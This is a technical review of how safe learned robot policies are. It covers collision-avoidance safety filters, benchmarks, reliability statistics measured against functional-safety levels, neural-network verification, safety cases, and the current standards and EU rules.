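*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims to be the first work to put a control barrier function on a VLA model. Its filter uses a second vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and the filter encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids serves as the barrier function h, and the filter adjusts the policy's commands to keep them apart. The adjustment takes 0.36 milliseconds, far less than the policy takes to run.

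To test the filter, the team built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks with everyday objects as obstacles. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. For the π0.5 model, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent, and the share of completed tasks from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Avoiding collisions helped the robot complete tasks because knocking things over often spoils the task.

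Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the program identifies the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Many of the remaining collisions happened because those conditions didn't hold. The second model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the obstacle, or the program discarded too many measured points and made the obstacle's ellipsoid too small. The rest of the arm had no protection.

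Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their program divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then calculates h everywhere in the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

with f negative and h = 0 on every surface. In two dimensions, the result would look like a rubber sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up in between. The filter checks the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. It doesn't have to recognise an object to avoid it, which makes it less dependent on learned vision than its predecessor.

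Solving a grid of 1-centimetre cells over the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow for a moving hand. The team instead combined 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace with 1-centimetre cells around the task, which cut the solving time to 8.5 milliseconds.

The tests covered four versions of π0.5 on SafeLIBERO under slightly revised rules. The older filter received the correct obstacle as input, so it didn't have to infer it.

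| Version | No collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

With VLPSA, the arm had a third as many collisions as with the older filter, but it completed about the same share of tasks safely because it more often stopped before finishing. Much of the reduction in collisions came from protecting the object the arm was holding.

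Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The arm placed a banana in a bowl twice, and h stayed positive throughout. This demonstrates the method well but doesn't give a failure rate. The system used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, which may well cost as much as a $3,000 arm. It updated the map 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel 5 centimetres between updates.

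Their h contains no braking distance. The proof assumes the filter can set the joints' speeds directly, so it applies to a real arm only if the joints follow the commanded speeds closely enough, which loose or worn joints may not do. The filter also calculates the arm's position from its joint angles and ignores scanner readings close to that position, so that it doesn't treat the arm as an obstacle. If a belt has skipped a tooth, the calculated position is wrong, and the filter protects the wrong region and may ignore readings from a hand. Unlike the policy, the filter can't correct this error visually, so it needs a more accurate body than the policy does.

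### Why 91 percent is not a safety rating

At an avoidance rate of 91.2 percent, about 141 of the 1,600 episodes ended in a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles the cameras never captured, objects slipping in the gripper, and a quirk in how the simulator handles contact. Better simulation might therefore raise the avoidance rate, but the rate still wouldn't be a performance level.

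SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle in a difficult place in every episode, so its result resembles a probability of failure on demand rather than an hourly failure rate (PFH). If a robot met one such obstacle an hour, it would average 0.088 collisions an hour, while PL d allows fewer than 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour. This comparison overstates the danger of collisions, since hitting a milk carton isn't an injury, but it also leaves out the risk from hardware faults, because none of the simulated episodes included a broken camera or a failing motor.

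A claim of PL d would also need component failure rates and evidence of careful development, which a benchmark can't provide. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because 1,600 episodes without a collision would establish with 95 percent confidence only that the collision rate is below about one in 530 episodes, and only in scenes like those tested.

Both filters also contain learned parts. On the real arm, VLPSA uses an object detector to remove the banana and the bowl from the map, because otherwise the arm could never touch them. If someone's hand is inside the detector's box around the banana, the filter may remove the hand from the map too. A builder who wants to certify the filter without certifying a neural network would have to find another way to decide what the robot may touch.

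### What a filter does to the policy

A filter can keep the robot safe but leave it unable to do its task. Hu and colleagues noticed that their filter sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the policy's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on a real Franka Panda arm.

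Two VLA models were tested on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle across the shortest path. Every model was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 that were either also ordinary, followed varied paths without an obstacle in the way, or went around an obstacle in several directions. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

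| Extra demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

All 240 runs with the filter were free of collisions. This is much better than the simulation result, but each run had a single, clearly visible obstacle, and the result is still compatible with a collision rate of about one in 80. With ordinary training, the filter mostly turned collisions into failed tasks. Varied training prevented many of these failures with the same number of demonstrations.

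Better training didn't remove the need for the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, π0.5 trained on the varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 80 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and 50 percent with unfamiliar ones. The version that had practised going around obstacles did worse, at 65 and 35 percent.

A filter that disturbs the policy can make the robot less safe as well as less useful. A policy that can't steer around an obstacle may keep moving toward it, so the filter has to intervene constantly instead of occasionally. An owner whose robot finishes one task in twenty has a strong reason to weaken the filter or turn it off.

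### What filters can add to functional safety

Hess and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined how filters fit the standards on functional safety. In their formula for the rate of severe harm, a filter mainly lowers the probability that a critical event goes uncontrolled. That probability would fall to zero if the engineers knew and accurately measured every possible disturbance and every state and command of the robot, and had proved that the safe set is safe. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that real robots only approximate these conditions, so a filter reduces the probability without eliminating it.

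A more dependable benefit is that a filter makes its assumptions explicit. An inspector who reads "a = 5 metres per second squared" can ask for the test report or demand a lower value, but can't do the same with a neural network's weights. Hess and colleagues also expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a whole class of situations, though they treat this as an open question.

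A filter enforces only the limits that someone has thought to specify. For example, one that keeps a minimum distance from people won't stop the arm from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Makers still have to identify the hazards and define where the robot may work, which is difficult for a general-purpose robot in a home.

Proving that the safe set is safe can also take as much effort as validating the learned controller. The method that finds the largest possible safe set calculates it on a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, one distance and one speed need 10,000 points, but the 14 joint angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm need 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸. Engineers therefore use approximations, which usually make the robot more cautious than necessary. According to Hess and colleagues, verified filters have so far worked in systems with few variables and well-structured surroundings.

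Uncertainty about the body makes this harder. Suppose an engineer knows only that an arm brakes at somewhere between 2 and 5 metres per second squared. The filter has to assume 2, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop the arm from 1 metre per second. If a hand appears at 0.20 metres, no command satisfies the condition, even though the arm might be able to stop. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) notes that most research deals with this case by assuming that a safe backup controller exists.

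Another approach is to measure the uncertainty in the robot's motion. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a safety filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a learned walking controller. The researchers recorded how the real robot's motion differed from a simple model and trained a second model to predict the differences, including their random variation. The filter uses these predictions to keep the probability of hitting an obstacle low. This suits an imprecise body well, but the guarantee applies only to a robot that behaves like the one in the recordings, so a robot with a worn gearbox would need new recordings.

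### A humanoid with separate safety control

The Italian company Generative Bionics tries to keep safety separate from the AI in its humanoid robot, Gene.01. The robot has independent safety-critical control systems and a skin that senses force, pressure, contact, proximity and temperature. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), chief executive Daniele Pucci distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case".

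The skin adds sensor diversity, because a frozen image or a dark room wouldn't affect it. But the headline of New Atlas' *Generative Bionics' smart robot skin prevents collisions* makes a strong claim, since force and contact readings begin only when the robot is already touching someone. Only the proximity sensors can prevent contact, and their range limits how fast the robot may move. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.02 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared has to detect a still hand at least 12 centimetres away.

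The robot's first planned job is welding in Fincantieri's shipyards, with welding tools in place of its hands, according to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026). A welding torch can burn someone without pressing on them, so a force limit does little to prevent burns. But the torch is easy to make safe, because a separate controller can switch it off without affecting the robot's balance.

The legs are harder, because the robot can fall if the separate controller cuts their power. In *Humanoid Robot Safety*, Synapticon, a German company that works with Generative Bionics on Gene.01's actuators, describes a safety project for an unnamed humanoid maker. The company says no standard safety architecture exists for humanoids, so each maker has to develop its own.

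Generative Bionics plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030. Until then, Gene.01 is evidence that a maker considers separating the safety controller from the learned policy worth paying for, but not that the separation protects people.

### When the added layer is enough

For a fixed arm, a safety-rated monitor can restore most of the safety margin lost with a cheaper body, if the arm has dependable brakes and the monitor has its own sensors and computer. In that case, the premise that no other layer makes up for the loss is false. The builder has to spend some of the savings on brakes, second encoders and scanners, but the arm may still cost less than the one it replaces.

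A filter that shares the policy's computer and camera is much weaker protection than a separate controller, because one fault can disable both the filter and the policy. It may prevent many everyday collisions, so builders have good reason to include it. But it can't replace a slip clutch or a weak motor, which would still limit the force after that fault.

The added layer works best on a light, weak body, because a failure then does less harm. If AthenaZero's monitor fails to stop an arm moving at 1 metre per second, the first impact on a chest is still well within the limit from ISO/TS 15066. For an arm with an effective mass of 20 kilograms, that speed is twice what is permitted, so its monitor needs to be far more reliable.

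## Whether a learned policy can itself be a safety function

A learned policy performs a safety function when nothing else keeps a humanoid upright or an arm away from a worker's hand. Someone then has to establish how reliable the policy is. It can't protect people from its own mistakes, but its makers might still be able to justify a figure for its reliability by testing the robot, proving properties of the network mathematically, or combining several kinds of evidence in a structured argument.

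### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If the rate were one in a million hours, the probability of seeing none in 3 million hours would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A test of that length with no dangerous failure therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. A hundred robots running without pause would take 3.4 years to complete the test.

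| PL | Rate to stay below, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 13 days |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 14 months |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |

One dangerous failure during the PL d test would raise the total test time required to 4.7 million hours. The performance levels are only a comparison here, because PFH covers random hardware failures and a policy's misjudgement is a systematic failure.

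The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble real use and that someone notices every dangerous failure. Hours from robots working alone at night don't show how the robots behave around people. A hundred robots in one warehouse meet the same shelves, lighting and work clothes, so their hours may contain much less information than the total suggests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the mathematics to test runs whose results depend on one another.

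### When the count starts again

Retraining a policy can change weights throughout the network, so a version that folds towels better may also move differently near a hand. In a conventional program, an engineer can often show that an update did not change the protective code. A neural network rarely keeps its protective behavior in a separate part, so the cautious assumption is that evidence from earlier versions does not carry over to a new one. If a developer releases a version every three months, 100 robots collect 219,000 hours on each. That is enough to support only a dangerous failure rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in PL a. Reaching PL d in three months would take about 1,370 robots. A company with a large fleet could do that, but only by letting people work beside the robots before it had that evidence.

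A new body raises the same problem, and cheap bodies make it worse because they vary more from unit to unit. A policy that learned to correct for 1 degree of gear play may react differently to 3 degrees.

To reuse safety evidence after changing the policy or the robot body, a developer needs an argument that the change doesn't matter for safety. For a new policy version, a good start would be to run both versions on recorded camera images and compare their commands. This would miss situations that only the new version gets into, because the recordings were made while the old version controlled the robot. For a new body, the developer could show that its braking and gear play fall within the range of the robots already tested.

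Conservative Bayesian inference turns such an argument into a number. An assessor starts with the confidence that earlier evidence justifies, such as the record of similar software, and updates it with test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst result over a whole collection of possible starting points. For example, suppose the old version's record justifies 90 percent confidence that the new version's rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The worst assumption about the other 10 percent is that the rate is just above 10⁻⁶. After T hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ is

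0.9e^(−10⁻⁷T) / (0.9e^(−10⁻⁷T) + 0.1e^(−10⁻⁶T))

This approach reaches 95 percent confidence after about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million without the earlier evidence. If the starting confidence is only 50 percent, it takes 3.3 million hours, so the old record does not reduce the hours needed. The benefit depends on how well the developer can justify the starting figure, which is hard for a retrained network.

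### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

A policy that attempts 100 tasks an hour and fails at 1 percent of them fails once an hour. If every failure were dangerous, that rate would be a million times the limit for PL d. Some failures are harmless, such as leaving a housing in the tray, but even if only one in 1,000 could injure someone, the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻³ per hour, still a thousand times the limit.

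A run can also count toward the success rate even if the robot endangers someone while completing the task, for instance by swinging a hot pan past a person's face before setting it on the stove.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often this happens in simulation. They used two existing benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks, with the tasks and success criteria unchanged, and checked each run against eight safety rules. The rules limit contact forces to 200 newtons, the movement of uninvolved objects to 5 millimetres, the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees and joint torque to 87 newton-metres. They also cover slipping objects and an arm that hits itself. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt rule doesn't apply when the robot slides a bottle into a wine rack.

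The benchmark also scores the severity of a contact, giving 0.005 at 201 newtons, 0.5 at 300 newtons, and 1 at 400 newtons or more. The team tested 24 policies, 18 on LIBERO with 800 runs each and nine on RoboCasa-365 with 900 runs each. Three policies ran on both.

| Policy | Tasks | Success | Runs with no violation | Successful but unsafe, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
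| π0.5 | Tabletop | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

VLA-Adapter had the best safety result on the tabletop but still broke a rule in 18 percent of its runs. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but was no safer. Across all nine kitchen policies, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one rule.

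Better policies tend to be somewhat safer. Over 18,000 comparable runs, 58 percent of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22 percent of successful ones. But most runs succeeded, so about two-thirds of the runs that broke a rule were successful.

These figures don't measure injury rates, because the scenes contain no people and even nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres makes a run unsafe. In one kitchen task, every success by every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be at fault. Simulated contact forces can be inaccurate, and on LIBERO they typically exceeded the limit for only one control step. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. The study is convincing evidence that a success rate can't replace a safety measurement, but it provides little evidence of how badly these policies would hurt anyone.

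Fan and colleagues also used the rules for training. They built 607 pairs of successful runs from 1,600 runs of π0.5, each pair starting from the same position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe run over the unsafe one. Averaged over three training attempts, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, while success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. Training can make a policy safer, but about one run in eleven still had a violation.

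### What a neural-network verifier proves

Formal verification aims to cover every input in a chosen set, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the problem as showing that a network f satisfies a required property ψ(f(x)) for every input x in a set X. The verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout X.

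Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer, as in this example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next computes z = y₁ + y₂, which equals 2x₁ and so also lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated and calculates bounds of −4 and 4 for z. If the safety limit is 3, the network is safe, but this verifier can't confirm it. The overestimate usually grows with every layer. Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs, or split the input range and check each piece separately.

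Splitting takes time because there can be so many cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. A good verifier rules out most of them together, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. Memory is also a limit because the calculation has to hold large matrices on a graphics processor.

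The best measure of the field is an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or by counterexample. These are some of the networks and the inputs that the problems covered:

| Network | Size | Inputs covered |
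|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 300 neurons | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million parameters | Camera shifts of about 0.01 millimetres |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

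Verifiers can therefore handle some large networks, but usually only for tiny changes to a particular image. A robot's camera moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.01 millimetres in ten microseconds. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16, and contains a language model, which verifiers struggle with. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives proven bounds for single blocks of language models, but the sets of inputs they cover are still too small to join the blocks into a proof about the whole model. In one layer of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, the set would have to be about five times larger.

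Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less capable. For one competition network trained to resist brightness changes of up to 8/255, the verifier could prove resistance on 35.5 percent of test images, and the network classified only 57.2 percent correctly even without those changes. The verifiers also make errors. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-place tool.

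The field is moving quickly, though. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Faster verifiers will extend proofs to larger networks, but someone will still have to write down the property to be proved, and nobody has a formula that picks out every camera image containing a person's forearm. A verifier can prove that slightly brightening one picture of a forearm doesn't change the robot's command, but not that the command was right or that the robot would recognise a forearm in a sleeve it has never seen.

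### Proving a small part of the policy

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids both problems by verifying only a small part of the policy. A large model processes the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network takes these numbers, together with readings from a safety sensor, such as distances measured by a laser scanner, and chooses the action. This network has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 parameters in the indoor version. One safety rule might be that the robot must not drive forward when the reading straight ahead is too short. The proof that the small network obeys the rule has to hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so it remains valid even if the large model completely misreads the scene.

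The verifier divides the small network's inputs into regions it can certify and regions it can't. In the certified regions, the robot carries out the network's action directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The team ran 100 simulated episodes per policy and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Success / violations without shield | Success / violations with shield |
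|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Indoor driving, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 1.3% | 71.3% / 0% |
| Indoor driving, VLA model | 91.2% | 80.1% / 2.7% | 68.2% / 0% |
| Outdoor walking robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 1.6% | 87.2% / 0% |

On a real wheeled robot, the policy completed 11 of 18 episodes both with and without the shield. It collided in 5 episodes without the shield and in none with it. With only 18 episodes, zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 percent for the shielded policy.

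This is the strongest evidence that a learned component can have provable safety properties, but the proof is weaker than "certified" suggests, because it allows unsafe choices in up to 0.5 percent of the certified region. The indoor robot makes four decisions per simulated second, or 14,400 an hour. If its inputs were spread evenly over all the possibilities, the guarantee would permit about 66 unsafe choices an hour with the VLA model. The tests produced none, so the true figure is probably far lower, but the proof alone falls far short of PL d.

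The proof also applies to sensor readings rather than to people. The indoor scanner has 11 rays spread over 180 degrees, so neighbouring rays are 31 centimetres apart at a distance of 1 metre. A person's leg can fit between them, and the small network would then classify the way as clear, which is correct given its readings. A denser scanner would help with this problem, but not with hazards that require an understanding of the scene, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of a glass cup placed too near the edge of a table.

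### Building a safety case

Engineers who can't test long enough or prove enough can combine what they have in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. For the arm at the workbench, the main claim might be that the policy slows the arm to 0.25 metres per second whenever a hand is within half a metre. The argument would then have to show that

- the training data includes gloves, sleeves, tools and hands of every skin colour;
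- the arm works only at this bench, in good light and with trained adults;
- tests with hands entering from all sides found an acceptably low rate of misses;
- a monitor stops the arm when the light fails or the images look unlike the training data.

Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and complements the standards on faults (ISO 26262) and on insufficient functionality (ISO 21448). According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), its process begins with the safety argument and the requirements for the AI component, and continues with data management and model development. This suits a learned policy much better than a standard written for relays, because developers derive the requirements partly from a definition of the inputs the component will receive and partly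 from weaknesses that appear in operation.

Researchers have completed safety cases for narrow learned functions, including one for SMIRK, a system that detects pedestrians and brakes a car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for driving systems built on VLA models.

A safety case still needs numbers that it can't supply itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The evidence also goes out of date, because a robot's surroundings and body change after delivery. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS, a widely known method for making safety cases,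 for concentrating on the development phase.

Suppose a hand comes near the arm at the workbench 60 times an hour and the policy is the only protection. To stay within a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the policy can miss no more than one hand in 60 million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 180 million approaches without a miss. If an independent monitor catches all but one in 1,000 of the policy's misses, the policy can miss one hand in 60,000. Showing this with the same confidence takes 180,000 approaches without a miss, or 3,000 hours at the bench, which a maker could realistically test. A learned policy can therefore provide a modest, measurable share of the protection if something independent provides the rest.

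### Why "general-purpose" is a difficulty of its own

Engineers specify a safety function for a defined use by stating which event triggers it, what the robot must then do, and how quickly. For the arm that handles metal housings, "stop within 0.3 seconds when a hand comes near" is a complete specification. A home robot may be carrying a sponge, a toddler's plate or a pan of hot oil, and stopping abruptly is the wrong response when it is carrying the oil, which could spill. SafeVLA-Bench has a similar difficulty, since it drops the tilt rule for the whole wine-rack task, even while the robot is only carrying the bottle. If the owner can give the robot any instruction, the maker can't list every use that would need a safety function.

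This affects every way of establishing reliability. Suppose a maker spreads 3 million failure-free test hours evenly over 1,000 household tasks. Each task gets 3,000 hours, which supports only a claim of less than one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. The combined figure of one per million hours applies to an owner who uses the robot for the same mix of tasks, but not to one who has it fry food all day. A verifier needs a specified set of inputs, and a safety case needs a defined use. The open problems that Li and colleagues list for VLA models include proofs that cover a robot's whole course of action and a standardised way to evaluate its safety.

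One remedy is to choose safety functions that don't depend on the task, such as a speed limit near people, and to keep them small enough to verify. Another is to release the robot for one task at a time, with a safety case for each, though its protection then covers only those tasks. None of these methods yet yields a defensible failure rate anywhere near PL d for a VLA model that handles any instruction by itself. The premise that a learned controller lacks known reliability therefore holds for general-purpose policies but is weaker for a small learned module with simple inputs and a fixed job.

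### The case that learned perception prevents injuries

A policy without a known failure rate may still prevent many injuries. A force limit acts only once the robot is touching someone, and it doesn't protect anyone from hot oil or a knife. A policy that detects a person turning toward the robot from 2 metres away can slow the robot from 1 metre per second to a stop at a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared, with a metre to spare. In Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that a robot that has to fall back on collision avoidance has made a mistake in an earlier decision. Cass wants makers to show that their robots keep learning from failures and unexpected situations, and doesn't accept polished demonstrations as evidence.

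Simple arithmetic supports part of the optimists' case. In this invented example, a robot that ignores people would touch someone once in 100 hours:

| Robot | Contacts avoided | Injuries per contact | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak body, policy ignores people | None | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Strong body, policy avoids people | 99% | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Weak body, policy avoids people | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |

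A policy that misses one person in 100 would never qualify as a PL d safety function, yet in this example it prevents as many injuries as a much weaker body does. Combining the two prevents far more injuries than either alone, so the optimists' argument supports adding learned perception much better than it supports giving up physical limits in return. The example also assumes that the contacts the policy fails to prevent are no more harmful than those it prevents. If it mostly misses toddlers and people lying on the floor, 99 percent avoidance prevents far fewer serious injuries than it seems to.

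Data from real workplaces could settle the question. A maker would need to randomly assign two groups of robots to sites, one with learned avoidance and one with an ordinary scanner, with the same bodies and tasks in both groups. It would have to record the hours people spent nearby, every contact and its force, every injury, and the policy version. If learned avoidance halved an injury rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, each group would need about 4.6 million hours for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If contacts were a thousand times more common than injuries, a halving of the contact rate would be detectable after about 4,600 hours per group. The force measurements would show whether the remaining contacts were milder or more severe.

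## What current standards and laws allow

An inspector can certify a robot arm that runs a learned policy without ever examining the policy. If a separate safety controller stops the arm whenever it moves too fast near a person, the certificate can cover that controller and ignore whatever issues the commands. Three questions about standards and laws therefore need separate answers:

- Can a robot that runs a learned policy get a safety certificate?
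- Can the policy itself get one as a safety function?
- Does a certificate survive an update of the model?

The word "certificate" also covers different things. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. For most machines sold in the European Union, the maker does this alone and adds the CE marking to declare that the machine complies. A maker can also pay a testing company to confirm that a machine meets a particular standard, though standards are usually voluntary.

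### What the Mantis MR-1's certificate covers

The MR-1 is a fast robot arm designed to work without a fence. In February 2026, its maker, Mantis Robotics, announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) lists a payload of 5 kilograms, a reach of 90 centimetres and a top speed of 10 metres per second. The arm has 47 safety functions, and the company says all of them are rated PL d. Built-in range sensors detect moving objects nearby, and the arm adjusts its speed in response.

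If the arm reached its top speed with a full payload, the payload alone would carry 250 joules, about 800 times as much as the heaviest permitted Class I arm. The MR-1's protection therefore comes from monitored limits and not from a weak body.

The MR-1 is good evidence that a fast arm can have safety functions at PL d, but it isn't evidence that a learned policy can reach that level. Mantis credits "physical AI" with letting the arm work quickly near people, but the announcement doesn't identify a neural network in any of the 47 functions, so it doesn't establish that SGS Fimko certified a learned component. The AI may lie entirely outside the certified functions, because a conventional program can measure the distance to an object and slow the arm down.

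The certificate also covers only the arm, not the finished workplace, so an integrator who fits a knife still has to assess the result. The easiest way to put a learned policy on a certified robot is to connect a VLA model to an arm like this and leave the certified functions unchanged, but the model itself remains uncertified.

### What functional safety standards say about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before modern learned policies existed. Its table of software techniques lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice to the assessor. The entry concerns software that decides how to respond to a fault, so it doesn't directly cover a network that detects hands. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle for such a network, because developers are expected to derive software from written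 requirements and check it against them.

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes three ways to combine AI with functional safety. Developers can put AI inside a safety function, build conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design a safety function. A robot arm with a learned policy and a separate speed monitor is an example of the second approach.

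TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies by how well developers can show that they are safe. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, developers need additional methods, such as further testing. In Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A small network with a few sensor inputs and one fixed job might fit Class II. A VLA model that has to protect people while following any instruction probably belongs in Class III, because developers can test or prove so little of its behaviour.

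TR 5469 sets no requirements, so an inspector can't certify a product against it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes its purpose as making developers aware of the risk factors, available methods and possible constraints.

The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, should go further, since its Part 1 is subtitled "Requirements". According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of TR 5469 and includes specific details on machine learning. Under the draft, as Jelizaveta Konstantinova describes it in a blog post for the IET, a British engineering institution, developers analyse possible faults, including gaps in the training data, then reduce them, test the system, assess its performance statistically and monitor it in use. They must also give explicit confidence levels and use representative data.

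For the arm at the workbench, the developer might then have to show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than one hand in 60,000, because "the network detects hands" would be too vague a claim. The test might have to use images that represent the gloves, sleeves and lighting at that bench. A separate AI monitor would check for declining performance, for instance after the factory buys gloves of a new colour.

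The series was still unfinished in spring 2026. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's listing for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Konstantinova expects such standards to extend ISO 10218-1, which assumes predictable behaviour, rather than replace it. If so, a learned safety function would have to meet both ISO 10218-1 and the new standards.

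### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets essential health and safety requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

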